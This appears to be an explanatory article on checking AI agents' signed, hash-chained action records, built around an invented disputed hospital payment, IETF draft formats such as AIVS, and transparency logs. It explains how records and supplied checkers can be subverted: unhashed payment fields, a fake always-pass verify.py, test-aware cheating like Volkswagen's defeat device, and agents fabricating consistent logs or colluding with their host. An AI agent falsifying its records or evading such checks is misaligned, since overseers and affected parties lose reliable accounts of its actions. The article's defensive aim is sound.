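# Independent Checkers for AI Agents' Records: Who Builds the Verification Software and Whether a Reviewer Can Bring Their Own

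## Agents, records, checkers and the people who review them

An AI agent is a program that uses one or more AI models to take actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing files, placing orders or making payments. The organisation that runs the agent is its operator. Operators keep records of what their agents did, some for their own use and some because the law requires it. A reviewer is a person or body outside the operator who may later have to decide whether to believe such a record. Reviewers usually use a checker, a program that examines the record and returns a verdict. Many specifications call this program a verifier. The operator often supplies the checker along with the record, so the reviewer has to decide how much to trust the verdict and whether a checker from another source would be more trustworthy.

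### A disputed payment

An invented company, Calder, buys equipment for hospitals and bills them afterwards. In March, its AI purchasing agent finds infusion pumps for one hospital, asks the hospital to approve the purchase on Calder's website, and pays the supplier €40,000. The hospital refuses to reimburse Calder because its buyer remembers approving €4,000, for a trial batch. Calder says the buyer approved the full amount. The buyer gave the approval on Calder's website, so Calder has the only record of it.

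The two sides agree on an outside reviewer, and Calder sends her the agent's record for that day, a public key and a checking program. She runs the program on her laptop and it displays "verified", but the record, the key and the program all came from one party to the dispute.

### Record formats proposed in 2026

People who work on internet standards described similar disputes in 2026. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks who is responsible when an agent goes over its user's budget or buys something the user had ruled out. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) imagine a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the request, and the user cannot tell which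 of them went wrong. They write that agents now take consequential actions without a person overseeing each step.

Ordinary logs do not help much here, because the operator can edit them. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, calls such a log "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact". Many record formats have been designed to make later edits detectable. Sahu cites seven other proposals for signed or chained records of agents' actions. Outside that group, Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reported in August on an open standard that relies on evidence from the hardware the agent runs on. The formats are incompatible. Sahu's records are lines of text, while Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, packs each record into a binary container, so a checker built only for Sahu's format cannot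 read Emirdag's.

Sahu's and Emirdag's proposals, like most of the others, are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual can submit one without anyone's endorsement. A draft is valid for at most six months and, according to the notice printed on it, should be cited only as "work in progress". The IETF lists Emirdag's draft as an individual submission, and the April version was set to expire on 15 October 2026.

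New drafts on agents' action records or approvals keep arriving. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts submitted during the last 7 days* (2026), in a listing that runs to 15 November, includes at least three, one already in its tenth version and none marked as adopted by a working group. The IETF itself has moved slowly on the subject. Kühlewind (2026) requested a session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and the IETF declined the request on 6 July. A session under that name took place later, at the San Francisco meeting that Flanagan describes. A reviewer in late 2026 therefore cannot assume that an operator uses any particular format, or that the format will look the same in six months.

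### Inside the record

Calder's record has three entries: the agent's request for the hospital to approve the purchase, the hospital's approval up to a stated amount, and the agent's payment. A signed entry for one action is called a receipt. In Sahu's format, a receipt holds an identifier, the kind of action, its details, whether it succeeded, the time, a public key and a signature. It can also name the agent and user concerned. Sahu lets the operator choose which actions to record. Emirdag instead requires exactly one record for every "material action", which includes transfers of value, contracts, access to regulated data, decisions that affect people's rights, and hard-to-undo commitments to outside systems. A €40,000 payment is a transfer of value, so it needs a record.

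A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, makes edits visible. Sahu and Emirdag both use SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the input produces a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

A program computes a hash from bytes, though, and pays no attention to meaning. Here are two ways of writing the hospital's approval:

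`{"amount":4000,"currency":"EUR"}`
`{"currency":"EUR","amount":4000}`

Two copies of an approval can read the same to a person but have unrelated SHA-256 hashes because their bytes differ. Each specification therefore has to fix a canonical form, one agreed way of writing the data as bytes. Sahu defines a new form, with the outer fields in a fixed order and the names inside the details sorted. Emirdag uses an existing published scheme, RFC 8785, as does Farley in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026). Two checkers that use different canonical forms will return different verdicts on the same genuine record.

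Calder also holds a private key, which is a secret number. Its recording software uses that key and the canonical form of an entry to compute a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature and the entry belong together, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a different entry. The public key does not identify its owner, so Sahu requires the checker to compare it with a copy that reached the reviewer by a separate route. Calder's parcel provided no separate route.

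A hash chain ties the entries to each other. Write m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the contents of Calder's three entries, H for the hash function, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the signatures, each computed over everything that stands before it in its brackets:

E₁ = (m₁, s₁)
E₂ = (m₂, H(E₁), s₂)
E₃ = (m₃, H(E₂), s₃)

Suppose the buyer did approve €4,000, and a Calder clerk who has access to the files but not the private key later changes the figure in the approval to €40,000. The entry is now E₂* = (m₂*, H(E₁), s₂). The link from the approval back to the request still holds because E₁ and its stored hash are unchanged. The link from the payment back to the approval fails because E₃ contains H(E₂), and a checker that hashes the altered entry gets H(E₂*). The signature s₂ also fails because Calder's software computed it from the old figure. The clerk cannot repair the chain by writing H(E₂*) into the payment entry,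 because s₃ would then fail.

Sahu publishes a small example of the same kind as a test vector, which is a fixed input and the result a correct checker must return for it. In this example, someone has changed the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts, and the checker must report a bad signature at line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

Emirdag builds the chain a little differently. Each record carries a chain value

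cᵢ = H( H(mᵢ) ‖ cᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ ‖ a )

where ‖ means "followed by", tᵢ is the time of the action and a is the agent's identifier; for the first record, 32 zero bytes stand in for the missing earlier value. The checker compares the contents with their hash, recomputes the chain value, tests the signature, and confirms that the record's sequence number is one higher than the number before it. Emirdag keeps the hashes, the time and the identifier apart from the contents. A reviewer can then check the order of Calder's records without seeing what other hospitals paid.

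All of this protects against tampering by the clerk but not by Calder. Whoever holds the private key can change the approval, sign it again, put the new hash into the payment entry and sign that again, and the rewritten chain will pass every test above. Sahu says that nothing in the format detects this. Zhang (2026) concedes in *Right to History* that a person with full control of the machine can likewise stop Zhang's own recording software, alter the stored data and rebuild the log. Detecting a rewrite requires a hash that somebody outside Calder stored beforehand. Emirdag therefore gives the chain to an outside custodian, and treats the protection as void if the operator and the custodian are the same party.

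### Who wrote, compiled, delivered and ran the checker

Programmers write a checker as source code, which is text that people can read. A compiler then translates it into a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that very few people can read. The file in Calder's parcel was a compiled program.

Specifications often describe checking as "independent", but they use the word in different ways. In Farley's draft, a receipt is independently verifiable if a reviewer can check it without contacting its issuer. Emirdag calls a custodian independent if it has no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. Sahu reports that "four independent verifier implementations" of the format exist. One is code shared by the receipt-producing software and a command-line auditing tool. Another is a web page that contains both the receipts and the program that checks them. A third is two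 extra modes of the same command-line tool. Sahu names no outside author for any of the four. They may all work as described, offline and without the operator's help, but a reviewer who distrusts the operator needs to find out separately who wrote the checker, who compiled it, who delivered it, and who runs it on whose machine.

In the first scenario, Calder's programmers write the source code and publish it. A university laboratory compiles it, and the reviewer downloads the compiled checker from the laboratory and runs it on her laptop. If the source code never compares the stored H(E₂) with a freshly computed one, the checker will miss a broken link even if the laboratory compiled the code faithfully.

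Suppose an association of hospitals writes the source code but has no staff to compile it, so it asks Calder, as a member of the trade, to do so. The association puts the compiled file on its website, and the reviewer downloads it and runs it on her laptop. Even if she reads all of the association's source code and finds nothing wrong with it, Calder may have compiled the file from different code.

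Delivery is the easiest of the four for a reviewer to fix. Suppose the association wrote and compiled the checker, but the reviewer used the copy in Calder's parcel. Calder could have swapped the file, so the reviewer can download a new copy from the association or compare her copy's hash with the one the association publishes.

The machine that runs the checker is a harder problem. In this example, the association writes and compiles the checker and gives it directly to the reviewer. Calder objects that the record contains other customers' prices, and insists that its own staff run her copy on a Calder server and send her the output. The staff could then give the checker a different record, or skip the checker and type "verified" themselves.

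Calder wrote, compiled and delivered the checker in the original parcel, and the reviewer supplied only the laptop. Such bundling is normal. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) allow one party to fill several roles at once in the May version of their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They warn that an agent and the software hosting it can collude when that software also records the agent, so they ask for an independent recorder or registration in an outside log.

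### Unaltered, complete and true

Suppose the reviewer overcomes these obstacles and gets a checker that Calder never touched. She might still hope to learn from it that the record is unaltered, that it is complete, and that it is true. Software working from the record alone can establish only whether anyone without the private key has altered it.

Checking the hashes can reveal some missing entries. If somebody removes the approval and leaves the request and the payment, the payment's stored hash no longer matches the entry before it. But if somebody removes the payment, which is the last entry, the shorter chain still passes the check, as Sahu and Toraman (2026, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*) both point out. An action that nobody recorded also leaves no gap. Calder's agent might have made a second payment through a banking website that the recording software did not cover,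 and the three entries would look the same. Sahu accepts the claim that a log has not changed since its signer wrote it, but rejects the claim that it shows everything the agent did. Zhang does argue for completeness, but the argument depends on every action passing through one trusted piece of software that logs it. A reviewer who holds only the log cannot tell whether that happened.

A valid signature does not prove that a record is true. If Calder's website wrongly stored €40,000 at the moment of the click, the software signed a false figure, and the signature is still valid. The time in a receipt comes from the signer's clock, which can also be wrong. Emirdag and Toraman both say they do not prove that the agent acted correctly. Toraman also separates three further claims that a reader might infer from a receipt, any of which can be false while the others are true: that a named person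 authorised this exact action before it ran, that a machine later in the process reported success, and that the intended effect actually happened.

For Calder's payment, the last two are fairly easy to check, since the supplier's bank statement will show whether €40,000 arrived. The approval is difficult to check because the hospital kept no record of it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format in which the party making a call can add its own signature to the same record. If the hospital's system had signed the approval in a similar way, with a key that Calder did not hold, Calder could not later have changed the figure on its own.

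## What a pass from the operator's own checker shows

At least one proposed format, *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), prescribes a bundle like the one Calder sent. It defines an archive that holds an agent's record, the key and a checking script, so the recipient can check the record offline with only the programming language Python installed.

Stone, of SwarmSync.AI, submitted the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (AIVS) to the IETF as an individual draft in March 2026. Stone also co-chairs a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that takes the specification as a starting point for discussion, according to W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group* page. The draft describes the check in enough detail for a reader to follow it by hand.

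A pass from the operator's own checker can mislead a reviewer. The checker may not examine the part of the record that somebody changed, or it may report a pass whatever it finds. The operator may also have known in advance how the reviewer would test.

### The contents of an AIVS bundle

An AIVS archive, which Stone calls a proof bundle, covers one session, a bounded sequence of actions by one agent. It holds five files: a log with one row per action, a manifest with the session's identifier and export date, a signature, the public key, and a verification script, `verify.py`. The recipient unpacks the archive, runs `python verify.py` and reads the result.

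Each row has eleven fields. The row's hash covers seven of them:

- `row_id`, the row's number
- `session_id`, the session's identifier
- `action_type`, which is "tool_call" by default
- `tool_name`, for example "browser.navigate"
- `cost_cents`, the cost of the action
- `timestamp`, the time of the action
- `prev_hash`, the hash of the row before

The hash doesn't cover the action's inputs (what the agent passed to the tool, such as a payee and an amount), its outputs (what the tool returned) or any error message. For a payment, it covers which tool the agent used and when, but not how much the agent paid or to whom.

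The operator's software then joins all the row hashes, hashes the result to get a single chain hash, and optionally signs it.

### Three actions and five edits

Suppose Calder had kept its record in this format, and the hospital's buyer really did approve only €4,000. The session has three rows, shown here without the session, type and time:

| Row | tool_name | Inputs | Outputs | cost_cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
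| 1 | approval.request | infusion pumps | sent | 0 |
| 2 | approval.read | request 1 | approved: €4,000 | 0 |
| 3 | payment.send | supplier, €40,000 | accepted | 0 |

In the March version, the software joins the seven fields with colons and hashes the resulting text. With r₂ standing for the hash of row 2, the text for the payment is:

`3:sess-7:tool_call:payment.send:0:1773480000.5:r₂`

The €40,000 does not appear in it. The 0 before the time is the value of `cost_cents`, which Stone defines only as the cost of the action. One operator might therefore enter the payment there, while another, like Calder in this example, enters only the fee for using the tool.

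The check has two parts. The script recomputes each row's hash from the seven fields and compares it with the stored one. It then reads the chain hash and the signature from the signature file and tests them against the public key in the bundle. When it finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that other programs can read. Here 0 means a pass and 1 a failure. A script that follows these steps and adds nothing of its own would treat five edits as follows:

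| Edit | Row hashes | Signature | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in row 3 changed from €40,000 to €4,000 | match | valid | 0 |
| Tool name in row 3 changed to "payment.quote" | row 3 fails | valid | 1 |
| Same, with new row and chain hashes but the old signature | match | invalid | 1 |
| Same, in an unsigned bundle or on a computer that cannot test signatures | match | skipped | 0 |
| Tool name changed and row hash recomputed, signature file left alone | match | valid | 0 |

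Anyone can edit the payment without a key by opening the log in a text editor and deleting a zero. The script still finishes with a pass, which reads "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified." in the sample output from the September version of *AIVS* (Stone, 2026). Changing the approval in row 2, the figure in dispute, from €4,000 to €40,000 also passes. A clerk without the private key could make that change unnoticed under AIVS, but not under Sahu's format.

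A new tool name is harder to hide because it changes the text that goes into the hash. But the clerk can quickly recompute the hash of row 3, since computing a hash needs no secret. The reviewer can then detect the change only by checking the signature, which is impossible if the operator never signed the bundle or the reviewer's computer lacks the software to check it.

The last edit in the table exploits a gap in the listed steps. The clerk leaves the old chain hash and signature in place, and they still match each other. No step, in March or September, recomputes the chain hash from the rows and compares it with the signed one, so a script that followed only those steps would accept the edited log. A careful programmer would probably add the comparison, because Stone defines the chain hash as a hash of the row hashes.

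### The limits Stone acknowledges, and the September revision

In the March abstract, Stone promises that any party can confirm that "every action in an agent session is accounted for and unmodified". Later in the paper, Stone writes that the chain reveals a change to any field, but it reveals changes only to the seven fields in the row that are included in the hash.

In March, Stone listed three things that AIVS does not prove. The recorded inputs and outputs may never have occurred, because a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. The times come from the operator's own clock. The public key in the bundle is "self-asserted", so it does not establish who signed. None of these warnings covers the edit to the payment, where the agent recorded a true amount and somebody changed it afterwards. A hash chain is supposed to reveal that kind of change.

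The September version has a longer list. Stone warns that an agent in control of its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and recommends a separate logging process for demanding uses. Stone also concedes that a signer could later disown a signature by claiming that somebody stole the key. For legal or financial evidence, Stone suggests additions such as getting a timestamp from an outside authority or registering the signed chain hash in an outside log. These would make the chain hash harder to replace later, but they would not protect the amount, because the chain hash does not depend on it.

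The revision did fix one fault in the hash. The software used to join the fields with colons, so two different rows could produce the same text. For example, an action type of "tool_call" with the tool "pay:send" gives `tool_call:pay:send`, and so does an action type of "tool_call:pay" with the tool "send". Since April the software has written the fields in a canonical form that keeps them apart. It still hashes the same seven fields.

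Stone deliberately left the inputs and outputs out of the row hash. In the September text, Stone explains that this lets operators shorten long outputs and black out passwords without breaking the chain. Passwords are a weak reason, because Stone already requires operators to remove them before computing the row hash, so the hash could cover the blacked-out version. Long outputs are a stronger reason, but a row could store a hash of the full output next to the shortened text. Emirdag's format already keeps hashes separate from contents so that an operator can withhold the contents.

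Stone's reference implementation is *Conduit*, a web browser for agents that exports these bundles. Its developers write on the project page that changing "any input, any output, any timestamp" breaks the entire chain. By Stone's definition, only changing the timestamp does, which readers could easily miss. The September draft contains a similar conflict. Stone claims "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran" when an agent runs JavaScript on a web page, then notes in the next sentence that the row hash does not include the code.

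An independent programmer who implements AIVS faithfully will produce a checker with the same blind spot. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the list of hashed fields with the facts in dispute, which she can do before running anything.

### A script that passes everything

Stone requires `verify.py` to return 1 if the chain is broken, but the operator's software is what puts `verify.py` into the bundle. In Conduit, the whole script is a piece of text stored inside the export program. An operator who edits that text once changes the checker in every later bundle. A complete dishonest checker for Calder's session could be two lines long:

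`print("Chain OK: 3 actions verified")`
`print("VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified.")`

Python returns exit code 0 when a script ends normally, so a program that reads only the exit code would also count this one as a pass. A reviewer who opened the file would see the trick at once. She would be less likely to notice an extra condition in one line of a full-length, otherwise correct script that makes it ignore a mismatch in row 2.

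A script can also pass a bundle it shouldn't without anyone being dishonest. Python's standard library cannot verify the kind of signature AIVS uses, so the script needs an extra library. If that library is missing, Stone has the script skip the signature "with notice" and still return 0, the exit code for success. A reviewer with a plain copy of Python will therefore get a pass based on hashes that anyone could have recomputed. She may see the notice, but an automated system that sorts incoming bundles by exit code will count the bundle as passed. Conduit's developers advertise a check with no external libraries and show "Signature OK" in the sample output. A reviewer should look for that line in her own output before relying on a pass.

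Since April, Stone has offered a separate copy of the checker in SwarmSync's public code repository for organisations that forbid staff to run scripts from incoming files. Stone describes this copy as "functionally identical". If Calder had tampered with the script in its own bundle, the separate copy would expose the tampering. It would not help in a dispute with SwarmSync itself, and it would still miss the changed payment.

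### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

A suspicious reviewer might test the supplied checker. She could run it on Sahu's published test vector, which has "mallory" in place of "alice", or change a digit in a copy of Calder's record and see whether the checker rejects it. A checker built to deceive can pass both tests. Its developer knows the published vectors, and could also store the hash of one altered record in the program so that it accepts that record and checks all others correctly. The reviewer's tests would then give correct results even though the checker wrongly accepts the disputed record.

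Volkswagen sold diesel cars that worked in much the same way. Before a manufacturer may sell a car, regulators measure its exhaust in a laboratory while its wheels turn on rollers and a driver follows a fixed speed profile. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American profile, FTP-75, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish these conditions so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test, which means manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

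Contag and colleagues took apart the software of the engine's control unit, which Bosch made and Volkswagen configured. One block of code, labelled the "acoustic condition", kept track of whether the car might be under test. When the engine started, it checked that the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure lay within set limits, which both laboratory and ordinary starts easily met. After that it compared the distance driven, d, with the time elapsed, t. For each test profile i, the software held a lower and an upper curve:

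dᵢ,lower(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ dᵢ,upper(t)

If the car left this band even once, the software ruled out profile i for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched the engine to its normal driving mode, which had weaker emission controls. Early versions had no bands, later ones had seven, and from 2009 some had ten. Three of the ten also used the steering wheel. Turning it more than 20° from straight ahead for about a second ruled out a test, since a driver on rollers has no reason to steer.

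Volkswagen's software treated the car as under test until it detected evidence otherwise. Mistaking ordinary driving for a test did Volkswagen little harm, because a customer's car would just run clean for longer than necessary, but missing a real test could have exposed the scheme in front of an inspector. General Motors had used a cruder cue in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine software treated the car as not under test whenever the air conditioning was running.

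Researchers at West Virginia University found the effect of Volkswagen's software without seeing any of the code. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired them to measure diesel cars in ordinary use. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on five routes in California. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The table gives the average emissions in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the limit in brackets:

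| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hills | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

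Thompson and colleagues report road results of 15 to 35 times the limit for car A and 5 to 20 times for car B. Both cars were well within the limit in the laboratory.

The portable equipment cannot explain the gap. When the researchers ran it alongside the laboratory's instruments on car B over FTP-75, it read 0.015 and the laboratory's instruments read 0.018. Cold engines cannot explain the gap either. A cold start raises nitrogen oxide emissions, but only the laboratory test included one, which should have made emissions lower on the road. The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested technical reasons why car B did so much worse than car C, such as a catalyst that was too small, and limited their conclusions to the three cars.

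They also identified the cars only by letter. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. The results led American regulators to demand an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. The agency also told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for such software, Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported.

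Contag and colleagues argue that an outside test can almost never reveal this kind of software while the test is running. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because they tested outside the published conditions with their own instruments. A reviewer can do something similar by running a checker from another source on the disputed record and comparing the verdicts. More trials of Calder's checker on sample files would have the same weakness as more emissions tests on laboratory rollers.

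Unlike Volkswagen, which needed elaborate software to guess when a test was under way, an operator that sends a record to a reviewer already knows the record will be checked. The operator also knows what the checker examines. Anyone who has read Stone's list of seven fields knows that the checker won't detect a change to the inputs.

### What a supplied checker is good for

Records can be damaged or altered even when the operator is honest. A disk fault can corrupt a file, an upload can stop halfway through a row, and an intruder or a dissatisfied employee can change an entry without the operator's knowledge. The operator's own checker can detect all of these problems, within the limits of its format, because its developers had no wish to hide them. Operators need such a tool themselves, and giving outsiders a copy takes almost no extra work.

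A failure from the operator's own checker is also better evidence than a pass, because Calder has no reason to send the reviewer a program that wrongly rejects its own record. If the program reports a broken chain, either the record has changed or Calder's software has a fault, and Calder will have to explain which.

Reviewers can read the code of many supplied checkers. `verify.py` is a text file, and a script that only recomputes hashes can be short enough to read in one sitting. Verdifax publishes its checker's source code so that auditors can read it, and states that the program tests only whether a bundle is internally consistent (Verdifax, 2026). *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents whose check anyone can run without an account or the vendor's permission. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recorder, told Zorz that vendors adopt it "because it closes deals",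 and that handing customers your own logs and asking for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". However, reading code takes skill, and it helps only if the reviewer runs the same file she read.

Publishing a checker also exposes its author to later scrutiny. A company that has given the same program to thousands of people cannot take back every copy, and someone may find a hidden exception years later, as happened to Volkswagen. Contag and colleagues downloaded much of the engine software they studied from a website that Volkswagen ran for repair shops. They examined 926 versions, covering eight years, and found a potential defeat device in 406. An operator that expects such an examination has a reason to keep hidden exceptions out of its public checker. That reason is much weaker for a script the operator generates separately for each bundle, because the recipient may be the only person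 who ever sees it. A reviewer who receives such a script should at least keep a copy.

### How much a pass should change a reviewer's mind

The value of a pass depends on how often an altered record would have failed. In an invented example, 10 of 100 operators have altered their records, and no checker ever rejects a genuine record.

If the 10 dishonest operators control their own checkers, all 10 altered records pass, along with the 90 genuine ones. After a pass, the chance that a given record was altered is still 10%, the same as before the reviewer ran the checker.

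Now suppose she uses an independent checker that catches 80% of altered records. It rejects 8 of the 10 and passes the other 2 along with the 90 genuine ones. Of 92 passes, 2 are wrong, or about 2%. In general, if p is the share of altered records and c is the share of those that the checker catches, the share of altered records among the passes is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

With c = 0, this is p. The starting share also matters. A reviewer in a bitter dispute might put the chance that the operator altered the record at p = 50%. With the same independent checker, 10 of every 60 passes would then be wrong, or about 17%, so even a good checker would leave her with considerable doubt.

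Supplied checkers do better if operators didn't make every alteration. Suppose operators made 5 of the 10 alterations, and intruders or employees made the other 5 without the operator's knowledge. Honest operators' checkers then catch 4 of those other 5, the same rate of 80%. That leaves 6 altered records among 96 passes, or about 6%. A pass from the operator's own checker is therefore somewhat useful to a reviewer who worries mainly about outsiders, but of very little use to one who worries about the operator.

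The figure of 80% is too high for many real cases, because even an independent checker cannot detect what the format does not record. If an operator deletes one embarrassing day and rebuilds the chain, as Zorz describes, an independent checker that sees only the file will pass it too. The same applies to a changed payment in an AIVS log. An independent checker that follows Stone's specification exactly catches none of those edits, so c is 0 and a pass leaves the chance of alteration at 10%.

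## Obtaining a checker and rebuilding it from source

The reviewer in Calder's dispute doesn't have to use the program in the parcel. Writing a new checker takes time and skill, so she would probably look first for another copy of an existing one. She then needs to know who could have altered that copy, and whether it was built from the source code that other people have read.

### Where a copy can come from

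| Route | Who could alter the checker |
|---|---|
| A file from the operator | The operator, for this one recipient |
| A package registry, from the operator's account | The operator, anyone who takes over the account, and the registry |
| A web page that contains the checker | Whoever controls the web server, at every visit |
| A third party's copy | The third party and its hosting companies, and the operator if the third party only passes on the operator's file |
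| Source code that the reviewer compiles | The author of the source, the site that supplies it, and the maker of the compiler |

A package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public site from which programmers install software with one command. If Calder owns the account that publishes the checker, Calder decides what goes into each release, even though a registry looks more official than an email attachment. Signatures don't help much. Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* (2024) points out that npm signs packages with its own key, which gives no protection if somebody breaks into npm. A signature from the publisher would only confirm that the file came from Calder.

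Installing a package can itself be dangerous, because an npm package may include a script that runs automatically during installation, before the reviewer has opened any files. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in June that waves of malware had reached Arch Linux's user repository that year, and that every incident the developer kpcyrd examined had used npm packages with such scripts.

A saved copy of a web page that checks its own receipts, like the one Sahu lists, is another file from the operator. If the reviewer opens the page on Calder's website instead, the server sends the program again at every visit. She has often logged in by then, so Calder can tell who is requesting it.

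Compiling the source code herself leaves the fewest people in between, though a compromised compiler could still insert something that the source doesn't contain.

### Targeted delivery

Suppose Calder publishes a checker that works correctly. Hundreds of customers download it, and two security firms read and approve the code. When the reviewer asks for the same version, Calder's server sends her a file with one extra condition, which accepts the disputed record whatever its hashes are. The firms' reports are accurate for the file they reviewed, but she has a different one. Because nobody else receives the altered file, it may never get the kind of later scrutiny that caught Volkswagen.

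The reviewer can guard against this targeted delivery by comparing the hash of her copy with the hash of a copy that someone else downloaded, preferably someone Calder doesn't know she is in touch with. Software can make that comparison automatically using a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without detection.

Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed such a log for Go, a programming language developed at Google. Go programmers build on modules, packages of source code written by other people. Go's download tool already stored a hash of each module and reported any later download that differed, but it had nothing to compare the first download with. A reviewer who downloads a checker only once, for one case, has the same problem.

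Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". They never seriously considered having one trusted server sign every module, because an intruder could sign a special version and show it to a single victim. They considered asking three or five organisations and accepting the majority's answer, but that would cost more. An attacker who had quietly taken over a majority would also leave no trace, so they chose a log, which leaves evidence.

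### How a transparency log works

Take a log of eight entries, each giving the name, version and hash of one piece of software, and write h₁ to h₈ for the hashes of the entries. The log's operator hashes neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, until one value is left:

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), c = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), d = H(h₇ ‖ h₈)
p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)
R = H(p ‖ q)

The operator signs R together with the number of entries, 8. Suppose the checker is entry 6. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends the reviewer h₅, d and p. Her computer works out h₆ from the entry itself and then calculates

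c = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), q = H(c ‖ d), R = H(p ‖ q)

If the last value equals the signed R, entry 6 is in the log. This inclusion proof takes three hashes because the log has 8, or 2³, entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash, so a log of 1,048,576 entries, or 2²⁰, needs 20 hashes (640 bytes). Go's log held 50,138,204 entries on 15 February 2026, according to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, so a proof there takes at most 26 hashes.

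The proof shows only that the entry is in the list the reviewer was shown. Google runs Go's log, and Google, or an intruder with its key, could keep one list for the public and another for the reviewer, which is called a split view. Entry 6 would hold the unaltered checker's hash in the public list and the altered checker's hash in the reviewer's list. Both lists would have valid signatures and proofs.

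Go's tool makes a split view hard to maintain. It stores the latest signed R and size it has seen, and checks that every later version of the log contains the earlier one unchanged. Once the server has shown the reviewer the false list, it must keep showing it to her and to nobody else. If it later shows her the real list, her tool stops with an error and keeps the two contradictory signed values as evidence. She can also upload her stored value to Source Spotter, an auditor outside Google, to check whether it is consistent with the log the auditor has seen.

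If Calder released its checker as a public Go module, it could not send the reviewer a special version 1.4.0, because the log already holds a hash for that version. It could still release a version 1.4.1 and tell only her to install it, but the hash would then be public, and anyone could ask why that version exists. The log does not cover a file that arrives in a parcel. Users can also exempt private modules from the check with Go's `GONOSUMDB` setting, so a reviewer should be suspicious if the installation instructions include adding the operator's checker to it.

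Someone also has to read the entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on whether the log's operator behaves correctly from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do only some of these checks and believe they have verified the log.

### Code Verify

A web page is harder to protect in this way, because sites change often and commonly send each visitor slightly different code. Meta offers a browser extension, Code Verify, for its own sites. It compares the code that WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram or Messenger loads in the browser with a reference held by Cloudflare, a separate internet company. Educated Guesswork calls Code Verify probably the most serious attempt of its kind.

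But Meta also wrote the extension, so a user who suspects Meta of sending an altered page is relying on a Meta program to report it.

The arrangement is still better than nothing, because Meta could briefly alter a page for one person, whereas an extension stays on the user's computer, where somebody can examine it. Educated Guesswork similarly argues that when a program updates itself, a check built into the publisher's own software protects users if the publisher was honest when users installed the software and became dishonest later. The reviewer can't assume Calder was honest at the start, so she would want the hospital association to hold the reference and somebody unconnected with Calder to write the extension.

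### Making two builds come out the same

A reviewer can use a log to confirm that everyone has the same compiled checker, but not that it was compiled from the published source code. To test that, the reviewer can compile the source again and compare the result with the distributed checker. This test often fails even when the checker did come from that source, because compiling the same source twice can produce different files.

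*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) uses the definition that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. Developers therefore have to remove every source of variation.

Levsen, who has worked on the problem since 2014, puts timestamps first among the causes. If the build writes the date into the program, a copy of the checker that the association compiles on Monday will differ from one that a laboratory compiles on Tuesday. The usual remedy is to set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed time, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) explains that build tools that support this setting, including the widely used compilers GCC and Clang, use that time instead of the computer's clock.

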